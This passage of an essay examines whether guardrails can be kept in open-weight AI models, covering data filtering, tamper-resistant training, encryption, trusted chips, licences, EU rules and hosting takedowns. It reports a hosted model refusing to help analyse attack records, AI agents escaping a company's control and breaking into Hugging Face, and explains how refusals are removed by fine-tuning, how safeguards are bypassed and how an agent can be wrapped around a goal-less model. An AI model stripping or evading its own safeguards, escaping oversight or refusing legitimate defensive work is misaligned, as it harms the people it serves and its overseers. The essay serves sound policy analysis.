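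Training data runs to hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read. The researchers used a language model to compile a list of telling terms, such as "pathogen", from about 24,000 scientific documents. A program then flagged every training document that contained at least two of these terms. In the strictest version, the researchers discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. In a milder version, a second, small language model reviewed the documents flagged in the final stage and restored the harmless ones, which reduced the share removed from that stage from 9% to about 5%. The review took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

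The models had 6.9 billion weights and were trained on 550 billion *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. The filtered models did about as well as an otherwise identical unfiltered one on subjects other than biology. They did no better than chance on a version of WMDP that hid the answer options to prevent guessing by comparison.

The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing subject for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what earlier methods withstood, and the models still resisted relearning it. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid another method called circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's processing of dangerous text. A Tapestry partner could therefore adapt a filtered model to its own language without accidentally restoring the dangerous knowledge.

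The 10,000-step attack took 17 hours on two graphics processors, or 34 processor-hours, and *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* puts the cost at about $200. The attack had not succeeded when the researchers stopped. By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes six operations per weight per token, so a model with 6.9 billion weights trained on 550 billion tokens needs about 2.3 × 10²² operations. A processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would take roughly 16,000 hours. For fine-tuning of this kind, R therefore lies somewhere between 34 processor-hours and the roughly 16,000 at which training a new model becomes the better option, and the experiment covers only the bottom 0.2% of that range.

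Money may not be the main obstacle, however. The researchers had a ready-made collection of texts, but an attacker would also need to collect the right ones, and it is unclear how hard that would be for truly dangerous knowledge.

A larger model may be harder to teach, or easier. The essay assumes that the cost C of restoring the knowledge grows with the number of weights N as

C = $200 × (N / 7 billion)^k

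If k is 1, a model ten times as large costs ten times as much to break. Suppose a developer wants a model with 700 billion weights to cost at least $10,000 to break in three years. If only hardware improves, cutting the cost by a factor of 1.4 each year, the model must cost at least $10,000 × 1.4³, or about $27,000, to break today. That is about 137 times the $200 it costs to break a model one-hundredth the size, so k must be at least 1.07. At the combined rate of 4.2, k must be at least about 1.8. The author knew of no published measurement of k and suspected that it may be below 1, because larger models learn from fewer examples and can infer missing facts from related ones. A cost of $10,000 would also not stop anyone who can already pay for a laboratory.

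Filtering fails if the attacker supplies the missing knowledge in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant summary. Adding circuit breaking prevented this until the researchers also fine-tuned the model. No combination of defences they tried withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied text.

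It isn't clear how much it helps an attacker to give a filtered model the papers left out of its training data, since the attacker could read them without a model. But human experts are better than novices at finding and using technical information, and a model trained on a subject may likewise do more with a paper than one that wasn't. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, nobody seems to have tested this on large models. A vaccine researcher can also give a filtered model the missing papers.

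Filtering also protects less when a comparable unfiltered model is easy to get. O'Brien and colleagues published an unfiltered version of their model so that others could compare the two, and anyone who wants a model of that size with the biology left in can download it. This does no harm with a small research model. But if one company filtered a powerful model and its competitor released a similar one unfiltered, people could get the biology from the competitor's model.

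Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. *Open Technical Problems* concludes from the work so far that filtering can keep a model from learning a whole field of science, but does not make tendencies such as refusing harmful requests more durable. Filtering does not always work for knowledge either. Wallace and colleagues found one version of it ineffective on gpt-oss. In computer security, attacking and defending a system require largely the same knowledge, and whether a filter can separate the two is an open question.

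### Could either method protect a guardrail objective?

A guardrail objective is a tendency, and both methods have worked least well on tendencies. The warehouse robot shows why. It stopped avoiding people when somebody changed the guardrail's weight from 10 to 0. That person didn't have to add anything to the robot, because avoiding people already required information about where they are and how they move. If the robot's makers had filtered people out of the training videos, the guardrail could not have worked, and the robot would have been dangerous to everybody.

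Training against simulated attacks has a different problem. TAR searches for weights that work well before the attack and badly after it. In the robot, the attack changes a number outside the world model and leaves the model's own weights unchanged, so the model makes the same predictions from the same images before and after. No training can make those predictions both bad, as L_harm would require, and good, as L_keep would require.

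The designers could feed the guardrail's weight into the world model and train the model to predict badly whenever the weight isn't 10. This is the deliberate dependence described earlier. An attacker with access to the code could defeat it by giving the world model a weight of 10 while using 0 to compare the plans. Someone can change the ranking in any released system where one part makes predictions and another part ranks them.

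The designers could avoid this by releasing only a network that turns images directly into movements, like the reactive mode in LeCun's 2022 design. But the robot could then no longer compare plans. Its caution and skill would also depend on the same weights, as in a safety-trained language model, so fine-tuning could probably remove the caution.

Filtering could still limit what a modified planner is able to do. A warehouse robot doesn't need to know how to handle firearms or laboratory equipment, so its makers could leave both out of the training videos. If someone then removed the guardrail, the robot could still run into people, but it would first have to learn any more specialised way of hurting them. How long that would take is unknown, though V-JEPA 2 is a discouraging example, since 62 hours of robot video were enough to turn its general knowledge into a skill. The protection would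 also be weakest for the general-purpose, human-level systems that LeCun hopes for, because people would want those to know about nearly everything.

### Scientist AI, a system without goals

Yoshua Bengio has proposed leaving goals, instead of knowledge, out of an AI system. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues describe a *Scientist AI* that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would form theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions and estimate how uncertain each answer is. The system would be *non-agentic*, meaning it would not pursue goals of its own, so it would have no reason to deceive people or resist being switched off.

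A Scientist AI is the hardest case for the view that outsiders can always remove what makes a system safe, because it has no guardrail module to switch off and no refusals to train away. It is safe because it lacks a part that chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of a goal, but that part is small enough for a person to add. They could write a program that repeatedly lists possible actions, queries the Scientist AI about the result of each, and carries out the one that best serves a chosen goal. In LeCun's design, the Scientist AI would be the world model, and the program would supply the actor and the cost module. V-JEPA 2 already chooses its movements this way, with the equivalent of 8,000 queries per movement.

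Such an agent might be slow, and its performance would be limited by the list of actions it considers. But its owner could build it without changing any weights, so neither resistance to fine-tuning nor filtered training data would hinder them. Making a Scientist AI better at predicting the effects of actions makes it more useful to science, but it also improves the agent somebody could build around it.

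One use that Bengio and his colleagues propose for a Scientist AI is as a guardrail against agents that people build despite the risks. The most direct safeguard for the Scientist AI itself would be to control who may question it and what they may ask. A company can do that on its own servers, but once other people have the weights, such control would require some kind of lock on the file or on the machine that runs the model.

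## Encryption, hardware and licences as locks on open models

The second premise of the argument is that anyone who has a copy of a released model can change any part of it. Tamper-resistant training can at best make changes harder. A lock would have to stop people from changing the file or from running the changed version. Engineers have proposed encryption and protected chips to do this, while companies, regulators and hosting platforms rely on rules.

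### Encrypting the weights

Alam, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *Deep-Lock*, encrypted every weight of a trained network separately. Their program derives a key for each weight from one master key and then calculates

locked weight = S(weight ⊕ key)

The weight and the key are strings of binary digits. The symbol ⊕ means flipping each digit of the weight where the key has a 1, and S is a fixed table that replaces the result with another string. If the weight is 1011 and the key is 0110, the first step gives 1101, which the table might turn into 0010. Reversing both steps requires the key, without which the network's stored weights are meaningless numbers.

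The researchers tested this on three small image classifiers, the largest with 1.25 million weights. The classifiers were as accurate as before with the right key and no better than chance with a wrong one. The researchers then simulated an attacker who has the locked network and a tenth of the training data. Further training on that data did not raise accuracy above chance, whereas the same attack on an earlier lock had reached 82% accuracy on one set of images and 79% on another.

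This shows that the locked weights are useless as a starting point. An attacker could still discard them and train a new network on the same data, and the paper does not report how well that would work.

Deep-Lock is meant to stop people from using a model they haven't paid for. Paying customers supply the master key with each query, so they could also decrypt the weights and change them. After an open release, everyone would have the key and could do the same. To prevent changes, the developer has to let people use the key without learning it. Alam and colleagues suggest storing it in a trusted chip inside the device, so the lock depends on their assumption that an attacker cannot read it there.

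### Chips that run only approved versions

Some processors have a *trusted execution environment*, an area that the rest of the computer, and ideally even its owner, cannot read. A developer can encrypt a model so that only this area can decrypt it. To get the decryption key, the chip must send a signed report proving which program it is running, a procedure called remote attestation. If someone set the warehouse robot's guardrail weight to 0, the program would no longer match the approved version and the chip would not get the key.

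*OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) rates this as one of the stronger ways to control a model that other people hold, and as ready for use on ordinary processors with a moderate slowdown. The paper considered the method unusable for large models because no commercial graphics processor supported it, but that has probably changed, since chipmakers have been adding support.

The method depends on the manufacturer having made no mistakes and on nobody being able to work out the secrets from side effects such as the chip's timing or power use. These conditions are hard to meet when the attacker owns the chip and can study it for months. A single failure could defeat the method, because someone who gets the decrypted weights out of one chip can copy them to any computer.

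### Running a model only with permission

Cheng and colleagues aim more broadly for a model that anyone can download and run on their own computer, but that works properly only with the owner's permission for each question. The user sends the owner a code calculated from the question, and the owner returns a token valid for that question alone. Without the token, the model's answer is poor or useless.

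The simplest lock is a check placed in front of the model. But Cheng and colleagues point out that anyone who has the file can find the check and delete it, a weakness it shares with a separate guardrail objective. They therefore want to build the check into the model's own calculations, so that removing it would cost as much as training the model again. They expect the full version to take years of research.

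They also proved that no scheme can be perfectly secure against someone with unlimited computing power and unlimited permitted answers, because that person can use the answers to train a copy. The number of answers sufficient to train a good copy grows with the model's complexity and with the inverse square of the error the copier will accept, so halving the error takes four times as many answers. The owner therefore has to ration permissions, but users could still pool theirs. Rationing would also work against LeCun's purpose, since he expects people to get most of their information through these models.

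One form of encryption, *fully homomorphic encryption*, comes with a mathematical proof that the weights stay secret. A computer calculates with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, and only the owner can decrypt the final answer. This typically takes 1,000 to 100,000 times as much computing, so an answer that normally takes one second would take between 17 minutes and 28 hours.

Encrypting the guardrail weight hides its value but does not stop someone from replacing it. The encryption key is public, so the robot's owner could put an encrypted 0 in place of the hidden weight. The developer would need proof that the answer came from the original model before decrypting it, but this design makes such a proof of use optional.

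The version that Cheng and colleagues built, OML 1.0, detects misuse after the fact. The developer trains the model to give secret responses to secret questions, called fingerprints. Companies that offer the model to the public sign a licence, report every use and leave a deposit. Inspectors send them the secret questions, and a company that gives the secret response without reporting the use loses its deposit. If a company fails to report a share α of its uses, n questions catch it with probability

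1 − (1 − α)ⁿ

If a company leaves 10% of its uses unreported, inspectors who ask 30 questions will catch it about 96% of the time. The researchers embedded about 1,000 fingerprints in a model with 7 billion weights with almost no loss of ability, and about half or more survived ordinary fine-tuning. Fingerprinting could work well for collecting fees from businesses, but it does little to protect guardrails, because inspectors can't question a copy that someone runs at home, and a company can remove the guardrail and still report every use honestly.

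### Does a locked model still count as open?

The EU's AI Act exempts developers from some paperwork if they release a model under a free and open-source licence, so the European Commission (2025) defined the term in its guidelines on general-purpose models. To qualify, the licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model, and the weights must be public in a form that people can modify.

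By this test, a model sealed in a chip is not open, because nobody else can modify it. A permission scheme also restricts use. Cheng and colleagues call the released copies of their models "immutable artifacts" and compare them to compiled software, which people can run without seeing how it works. The word "open" in their title refers only to access.

Retraining a robot's world model for a hospital's corridors and switching off its guardrail both involve changing numbers in a file, and encryption has no way to block only the second. If it blocks both, the hospital can't make the adaptations that made an open model useful. Leaving the hospital free to make any change means that everyone else can also remove the guardrail.

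A developer could examine each adapted version and approve it for use on the protected chips. The hospital would get its robot, but the developer would decide which adaptations are allowed. LeCun wants open models so that no company has this power, and a Project Tapestry partner whose version needed approval would not "fully own and control" it. An international panel might use the power more fairly than a company, but it would still need to be able to reject adaptations.

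The European Commission allows developers of open models to verify who is downloading them, provided they don't discriminate unfairly. This milder control may deter casual misuse, but it cannot stop anyone who passes the check from sharing the file.

### Locking only the guardrail

Cheng and colleagues also describe a compromise in which the developer protects only a small core of the model, such as its safety gates, and merely scrambles the software around it. Protecting a smaller core slows the model down less. This approach might seem to suit LeCun's suggestion that everybody share a minimum set of guardrails and communities be free to adapt the rest of the system.

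In the warehouse robot, the protected chip would hold the guardrail and the step that compares plans, while the world model stayed open. But the robot's owner could bypass the chip by connecting the open world model to her own planner. The lock works only if the chip also holds something the system needs and the owner cannot easily replace.

Few parts of a planner fit that description. A programmer can rewrite the comparison step quickly. In V-JEPA 2, the network that predicts the effects of the arm's movements is cheap to retrain. The encoder is expensive to replace, but it is also the part other laboratories most want to build on. Locking it would protect the guardrail but withhold much of the benefit of the release.

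For a robot, a better place for a narrow lock is between the planner and the motors. A protected controller could block any movement above a certain speed or force near a person, whichever planner sent the command. The hospital could then retrain the entire planner, and anyone who wanted to evade the limit would have to replace the electronics, which most firms wouldn't bother to do. The controller would need its own sensors, because otherwise the owner could feed it false information about where people are.

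This compromise is worthwhile for guardrails that engineers can state precisely, such as limits on force. It can't help when the harm comes from advice or a computer program, because the answer reaches the user without passing through a motor. It also makes a mistaken rule, such as a ban on all contact with people, harder to correct, because only the key holder can change it.

### Licences that forbid removal

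A rule written in words can allow the hospital's change and forbid the other, which encryption cannot do. NVIDIA tried this in the licence for some of its open models. The first version of the Open Model License, published in June 2024, did not mention guardrails (NVIDIA, 2024). By April 2025 NVIDIA had added a clause under which anyone who bypassed, disabled or weakened a safety guardrail automatically lost all rights to the model. The clause also covered a guardrail's "hyperparameter", a setting such as the robot's guardrail weight.

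In October 2025 NVIDIA (2025) relaxed the clause. People now lose their rights only if they remove a guardrail "without a substantially similar Guardrail appropriate for your use case". A hospital may replace NVIDIA's guardrail with a similar one that suits its patients. This is close to what LeCun seems to want, since users may adapt the protection but not drop it.

NVIDIA has since moved away from the idea. Its newer Open Model Agreement, released in April 2026, has no guardrail clause and grants rights irrevocably, except to people who sue over patents or copyright (NVIDIA, 2026). In May, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that NVIDIA would use another permissive licence, OpenMDW-1.1, for future models in four families, including the robot model GR00T and Cosmos, the video model that V-JEPA 2's developers turned into a planner. Fontana (2026) noted in *For Approval* that NVIDIA had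 released at least one model under this licence by late August. The Linux Foundation presents the change as relief from restrictive terms that vary between developers.

While it applies, the guardrail clause gives an established company good reason to comply, because the company could lose the right to sell its product. It gives a criminal hardly any reason, since NVIDIA would have to learn of the change, identify who made it and then bring a claim. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) concludes that developers often have limited means of enforcing such terms. It cites reports that people used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited.

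A model whose licence bans removing guardrails may well not count as open under the Commission's guidelines. The guidelines let a licence restrict uses that would pose a significant risk to safety, security or fundamental rights. But they describe modification as a right to alter the model without restrictions, and such a ban restricts how the model can be altered.

### When a modifier becomes responsible in the EU

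A law can bind people who never agreed to a licence. The AI Act places duties on the *provider* of a general-purpose model, normally the company that develops it and puts it on the European market. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies the model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (large-scale danger from the most advanced models).

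The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original's training computation, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others.

Removing a guardrail takes far less computing than this threshold. Training a given model takes computing roughly in proportion to the amount of text, so for a model trained on 6 trillion tokens, the threshold corresponds to fine-tuning on about 2 trillion. Fine-tuning on a hundred harmful examples of 1,000 tokens each, repeated ten times, uses one million tokens, or one two-millionth of the threshold.

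The European Commission calls the threshold indicative, so one could argue that removing a very capable model's refusals changes its systemic risk, even if doing so takes little computing. But the Commission's *General FAQ* describes the threshold as the specific test and says that most fine-tuning will fall below it. The guidelines are not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice could read the law differently. A person who modifies a model for private use has not put the modified model on the market.

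The guidelines are stricter on the original developer. The Commission does not accept safeguards as evidence that a model lacks systemic risk, so a company cannot use them to escape the rules for such risk. The Commission also justifies its threshold on the grounds that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee the effects of such large modifications. This implies that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones, including the removal of refusals. OpenAI did roughly this when it tested how dangerous others could make gpt-oss.

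Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It may also order a company to recall a model, which would stop that company's sales and downloads but would not remove the copies people already have. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Commission's AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies. The details may still change. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) also reports new guidance on general-purpose models.

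### What the hosting platform removes

Most people who want a modified copy download one that somebody else has made, so the websites that host models can limit how far such copies spread. Hugging Face, the main one, prohibits content designed to gain unauthorised access to systems or to generate malicious code, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. The penalties go as far as permanently closing an account.

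Hugging Face's policy depends on what a model is designed for. A copy that has only lost its refusals will help with a cyberattack or a crime novel, and its maker may have intended neither. In *Announcing our new Community Policy*, the company says that judging the risks of models takes more in-depth analysis than judging static content.

*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, November 2026) describes how Hugging Face was applying the policy. In early October, the company removed a modified model whose maker openly advertised it for cyberattacks. Other models with similar advertising stayed up, as did other modified models by the same maker, including one that people could download after accepting some conditions. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed that model and left the others.

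Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that offering the results to everybody is different. That seems right, because consistently taking down modified models would add some effort for people who now need none. A single takedown among thousands of such models adds very little. NVIDIA, which dropped the guardrail clause from its newer licences, also gains a say in Hugging Face's takedown policy by buying the company.

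### Why a lock on the weights leaves the design free

Locking a model's weights cannot stop someone from building a similar model without the guardrails, because the builder never uses the developer's file. Even if Meta had encrypted V-JEPA 2's weights, a laboratory could still have trained its own version from the paper. NVIDIA's guardrail clause would not apply to a model built independently either, since it covers only NVIDIA's models and works based on them. A copyright licence does not extend to the ideas in a paper.

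EU law treats builders more strictly than modifiers in one respect. A company that trains a new general-purpose model and puts it on the European market is a provider without any comparison to an earlier model. But the Commission's rough test for a general-purpose model is whether it can generate language, images or video. A planner like V-JEPA 2, which produces movements, would probably fail that test, though rules for robots and other machines might apply to the finished product.

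A hardware lock could do more. If a robot's controller ran only software that the manufacturer had signed, it would reject a planner built from a paper as well as a modified copy. This is practical for one manufacturer's robots. To prevent people from leaving out the guardrails anywhere, every computer powerful enough to run the planner would need the same restriction, and whoever approved the software would have more control over AI than the companies LeCun worries about.

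## Whether well-behaved systems can contain modified copies

Nobody has found a way to keep the guardrails in every copy of an open model and in every system built from a published design. How much harm this causes depends on what people do with unguarded systems and how well everyone else can defend against them.

### How many modified copies there are

In May 2026 Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models modified with one popular method to remove their refusals, compared with about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report. NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, found that copies made with this method outnumber those made with other methods. Casper had put the number of models without safeguards at about 7,000 six months earlier, so he presumably counted more broadly.

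Counts like these probably depend on how uploaders describe their own files. An uploader may claim to have removed a model's refusals but have done it poorly, or may remove them without saying so. Many of the files may also be versions of the same few models. The tenfold increase is therefore better evidence of growing interest than of the exact number of working copies.

It is even harder to count the people who use them, because developers receive no data from a model running on somebody's own computer. The cybersecurity companies SentinelOne and Censys spent 293 days examining publicly accessible computers on the internet that run open models. According to Newsmax's *Open-Source AI Models Vulnerable to Criminal Misuse, Researchers Warn* (2026), a Reuters report, they found hundreds of cases where someone had explicitly removed the guardrails. They could read the owner's standing instructions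 in about a quarter of the models, and judged that 7.5% of these instructions could enable harmful activity. That is about 2% of all the models they observed. The survey misses every computer that isn't exposed to the internet.

Some people have good reasons to want a model that never refuses. Noam Schwartz, the head of the AI security company Alice, told NPR that such models help catch criminals and study computer security. Samuel Hunter of NCITE said that police could use one to simulate a terrorist attack. Others have used them to make pornography, and someone in a chat room for supporters of Islamic State claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. These are anecdotes, and nobody knows how common each kind of use is.

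The largest models are harder to misuse because they need expensive hardware. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) is a joint work of Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, the company behind the GLM series of open models. It concludes that the danger from the largest models comes mainly from well-resourced groups. But only one such group needs to publish its modified copy for others to obtain it. The fourth premise, that some people will remove guardrails, is clearly true of language models.

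### "My good AI against your bad AI"

In early 2024, the TIME journalist Billy Perrigo asked LeCun what would happen if someone who wanted to dominate others programmed that goal into an AI. LeCun answered, "it's my good AI against your bad AI." He expected smarter, well-behaved systems to take down the badly behaved ones, as police and armies do with people.

Perrigo objected that police and armies have a monopoly on the use of force, and that nobody would have such a monopoly in a world of open-source AI. LeCun replied that in the United States anyone can buy a gun, and that the police keep their legal monopoly even though many people have very powerful weapons. Perrigo asked whether that was going well. LeCun said that guns were a much bigger danger to North Americans than AI. He added that there are millions of ways to build a bad AI, but what matters is whether there is a way for it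 to go right.

LeCun is correct that police can keep order in a country full of guns. But police can call for reinforcements, search houses and arrest people, and few gun owners could hold out for long. Defenders don't automatically have a similar advantage if everybody can download the most capable AI. His last remark also addresses a different question, since one good design would show that AI can go right but would not stop somebody else from using a bad one.

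Taking down a modified copy is also difficult. A well-behaved AI can't delete a file from a stranger's laptop, and breaking in to do so would be a crime. It can filter out fraudulent emails or find software flaws before intruders use them. In practice, well-behaved systems would mostly protect the targets, and the attackers' copies would keep running.

For well-behaved systems to contain modified copies, the defenders must have greater ability or some other advantage. Defence must also be able to keep pace with the threats, and guardrails must not prevent the well-behaved systems from helping the defenders.

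### Are the defenders ahead?

A modified copy starts out with the same abilities as the original. In an objective-driven system whose guardrails are hard constraints, the intact version even has a slight disadvantage, because it chooses from fewer plans:

lowest task cost among permitted plans ≥ lowest task cost among all plans

If the best plan is a permitted one, both versions do equally well. Otherwise, the modified version does better at its task. The parking shield was an exception because the vehicle's predictions were unreliable and avoiding collisions was part of the task. A defender who wants to be "smarter", as LeCun puts it, therefore needs a better world model, more computing power or more information. A bank, for example, knows its own network better than a burglar does.

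Some defenders currently have access to better models because the best ones are closed. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the most capable open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap on its index of general ability was 8 points, similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

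The four-month estimate may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares results on public tests with results on private ones, which developers cannot prepare for. It concludes that the gap is almost twice what public tests show, which would make it closer to eight months. The private results may overstate the gap, however, because testers sometimes run open models through outside providers that serve degraded versions. The gap also varies by task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs.

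In computer security, the gap between open and closed models has been narrowing. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, released by Z.ai in June 2026, trailed the best closed models by four to seven months. It had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models from the first nine months of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) rated GLM-5.2's hacking ability as similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February 2026.

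This lead supports LeCun's argument in the short term, but it comes from the closed development he wants to replace. If Project Tapestry produced an open model as good as any closed one, attackers would have it too. Defenders would then need greater numbers or more computing power to win. Law-abiding people outnumber attackers, but a few companies own much of the computing power, so depending on it would bring back the concentration of power that LeCun fears.

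### Testing the worst version of a model

The defenders' lead matters less if even the worst modified copy can't do much. The most thorough test of this was in 2025, when OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had skilled staff and millions of dollars' worth of computing but could not build an equally good model from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they removed the model's refusals and trained one version further in biology and another in hacking.

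The open models used for comparison, from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, did not get the same extra training, so their worst versions would probably have scored higher than the study suggests. The comparison therefore overstates how much gpt-oss adds to the existing danger.

In other respects the tests may have understated the danger. The researchers had little training data for some skills, and no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They also gave the models fairly simple tools. An attacker with better tools, or with techniques discovered after 2025, might get more out of the same weights.

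The results are also dated, because open models have since become more capable. On Epoch's index, gpt-oss scored about 141 and OpenAI's closed model o3 about 147, while Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scored about 152. The margins of error overlap, and the index measures general ability, so Kimi K2.6 is not necessarily better than o3 at anything dangerous. But developers of the best open models probably can't reassure people as OpenAI could in 2025, by showing that their model is weaker than o3.

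### Cyberattacks

The extra training improved gpt-oss least at hacking. The version trained for hacking did slightly better than the original on professional-level exercises, but the difference was within the margin of error. On five simulated computer networks, every model, including o3, failed every time unless it received hints.

Most of the failures happened because the model managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up too early on promising approaches. These weaknesses have little to do with hacking, so a later model that is better at long tasks in general could become a better hacker even if its developer never trained it to hack.

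Persistence can also make up for some lack of skill. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional exercise to solve three-quarters of them. Hundreds of attempts on a live system are likely to attract attention, but someone with a copy of open-source software on their own computer can search it for flaws and fail any number of times without being noticed.

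A year after gpt-oss, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, a model trained specifically to find software flaws. Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it could build complete attacks on its own. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts at tasks based on flaws in the Chrome browser, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release generally in the spring.

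The researchers also weakened GLM-5.3's refusals and found that the model still performed most of its normal tasks. This step was often unnecessary, since simple techniques got past the safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic has an interest in this result because it sells a competing product. CAISI, which has no such interest, found that the safeguards of the earlier GLM-5.2 also allowed it to help develop attacks.

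Weeks before GLM-5.3 appeared, the evidence was more reassuring. American and British government testers gave 41 of the Chrome tasks to Kimi K3, another open model, and it did not achieve the most severe outcome on any of them. The most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it on an average of 20. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026), an article in the newsletter The Batch, took these results as a sign that alarm about open models may exceed the threat. The closed models' score also suggests that the best of them are well ahead of both Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, though the two tests may count success differently.

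Whether defenders can use their lead depends on how fast they repair software. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in important programs. Suppose they repair 15% of the remaining flaws each month. The number left after t months is

10,000 × 0.85ᵗ

With a four-month lead, about 5,200 flaws remain when attackers get a similar model, compared with about 2,700 with an eight-month lead. Faster repairs would also roughly halve the number of flaws left for attackers to find, and they don't require anybody to keep a model closed.

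A software fix protects only the computers that install it, and it can show attackers where the flaw was. Anthropic's researchers gave a smaller version of GLM-5.3 public information about two known flaws, and the model combined the flaws into a working attack. This took 20 minutes of human attention and cost $20.40. People who update their browsers promptly would have been safe, but many devices get their updates late or never.

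LeCun's argument is strongest here, because defenders can use the same skills as attackers, test their own systems first, and protect millions of people with one good repair. But they have to spend money and effort before the attack, and a hospital with old equipment may not be able to do that, however good its AI is.

### Biological threats

A biological attack takes materials and laboratory skill as well as information, as LeCun points out, and the gpt-oss results partly support him. On long written questions about creating a biological threat, the modified model scored above the researchers' estimate for human experts. But it did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had trained it for that task. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. In tests by SecureBio, a non-profit,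 it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than a DeepSeek model that could search the web.

OpenAI had already treated another closed model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology in July 2025, meaning it might give beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats. If open models followed it with a lag of four to eight months, one would have reached that level between November 2025 and March 2026. But Epoch's estimate of the lag is for general ability, so this is a reason to test the newest open models, not evidence that they are dangerous.

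If such a model helps someone make a pathogen, a well-behaved AI can do much less about it than about a software flaw. It can design a vaccine faster, but people still have to test the vaccine, manufacture it and give it to millions. The more promising defences interrupt the attacker earlier. For example, companies that make DNA to order can check each order for dangerous sequences. Tse and colleagues count such checks, along with better computer security, as part of a society's resilience. Governments and companies have to set up these defences in advance, but they don't need a smarter AI than the attacker's to do it.

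The two threats also differ in how many failures a society can tolerate. A rough measure is

expected harm = number of attempts × share that get past the defences × harm per success

Defences that stop 99% of attempts would be acceptable to a bank facing computer fraud, but disastrously inadequate against the release of a deadly pathogen. If criminals attempt 10,000 frauds and each success costs $50,000, 100 succeed and the total loss is $5 million. If ten people try to release a pathogen that would kill a million people, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, and the expected number of deaths is 100,000.

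Mark Zuckerberg, a prominent supporter of LeCun's idea, argued in the Wall Street Journal in 2026 for a balance of power as the foundation of safety, but according to Open Forum's *Balance of terror*, he exempted biological threats. That exception means that good AI is not a general answer to bad AI. David Wroe, a fellow at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, goes further in the article, arguing that if the strategy needs an exception for the most dangerous use, it can't be very reliable for cyberattacks either. This doesn't follow, because defenders can repair software much faster than they can vaccinate a population.

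### When guardrails get in the defenders' way

The well-behaved systems in LeCun's answer have intact guardrails, which can also stop them from helping. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test that went wrong and obtained some datasets and passwords. Hugging Face tried to analyse the records of the attack with a commercially hosted language model, but the model refused on safety grounds. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2 on its own computers. In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, Andrew Ng (2026) presents this as a clear example of open models making defence easier. He adds that Hugging Face did not have to send the records, which contained stolen passwords, to another company.

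The records of an attack look much like preparations for one, so it isn't surprising that a guardrail confused the two. A provider can reduce the problem by verifying defenders and relaxing the guardrails for them, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. But Hugging Face needed help quickly, and a victim may not have thought to apply for access in advance. Verification also doesn't help an organisation that can't send its records to an outside provider.

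Ng's example shows that defenders benefit from having a capable open model, but not that the most capable models should be open, since GLM-5.2 was months behind the best closed ones and still good enough for the job. The defenders also used it only to analyse the attack after the intruders had got in. Its usefulness may have come partly from the loose safeguards that CAISI criticised, which are just as convenient for attackers.

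The case also fits LeCun's picture badly because the attackers were AI agents that had escaped a leading company's control. The "bad AI" therefore came from a developer with no wish to harm Hugging Face, and the "good AI" was the one less averse to hacking.

Guardrail objectives could also prevent a well-behaved system from protecting people against a modified one. A warehouse robot forbidden to touch anyone could not push a worker out of the path of a modified robot. The designers could write an exception for rescues, but someone might trick the robot into pushing people by making an ordinary situation look like a rescue.

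### The dispute over open release

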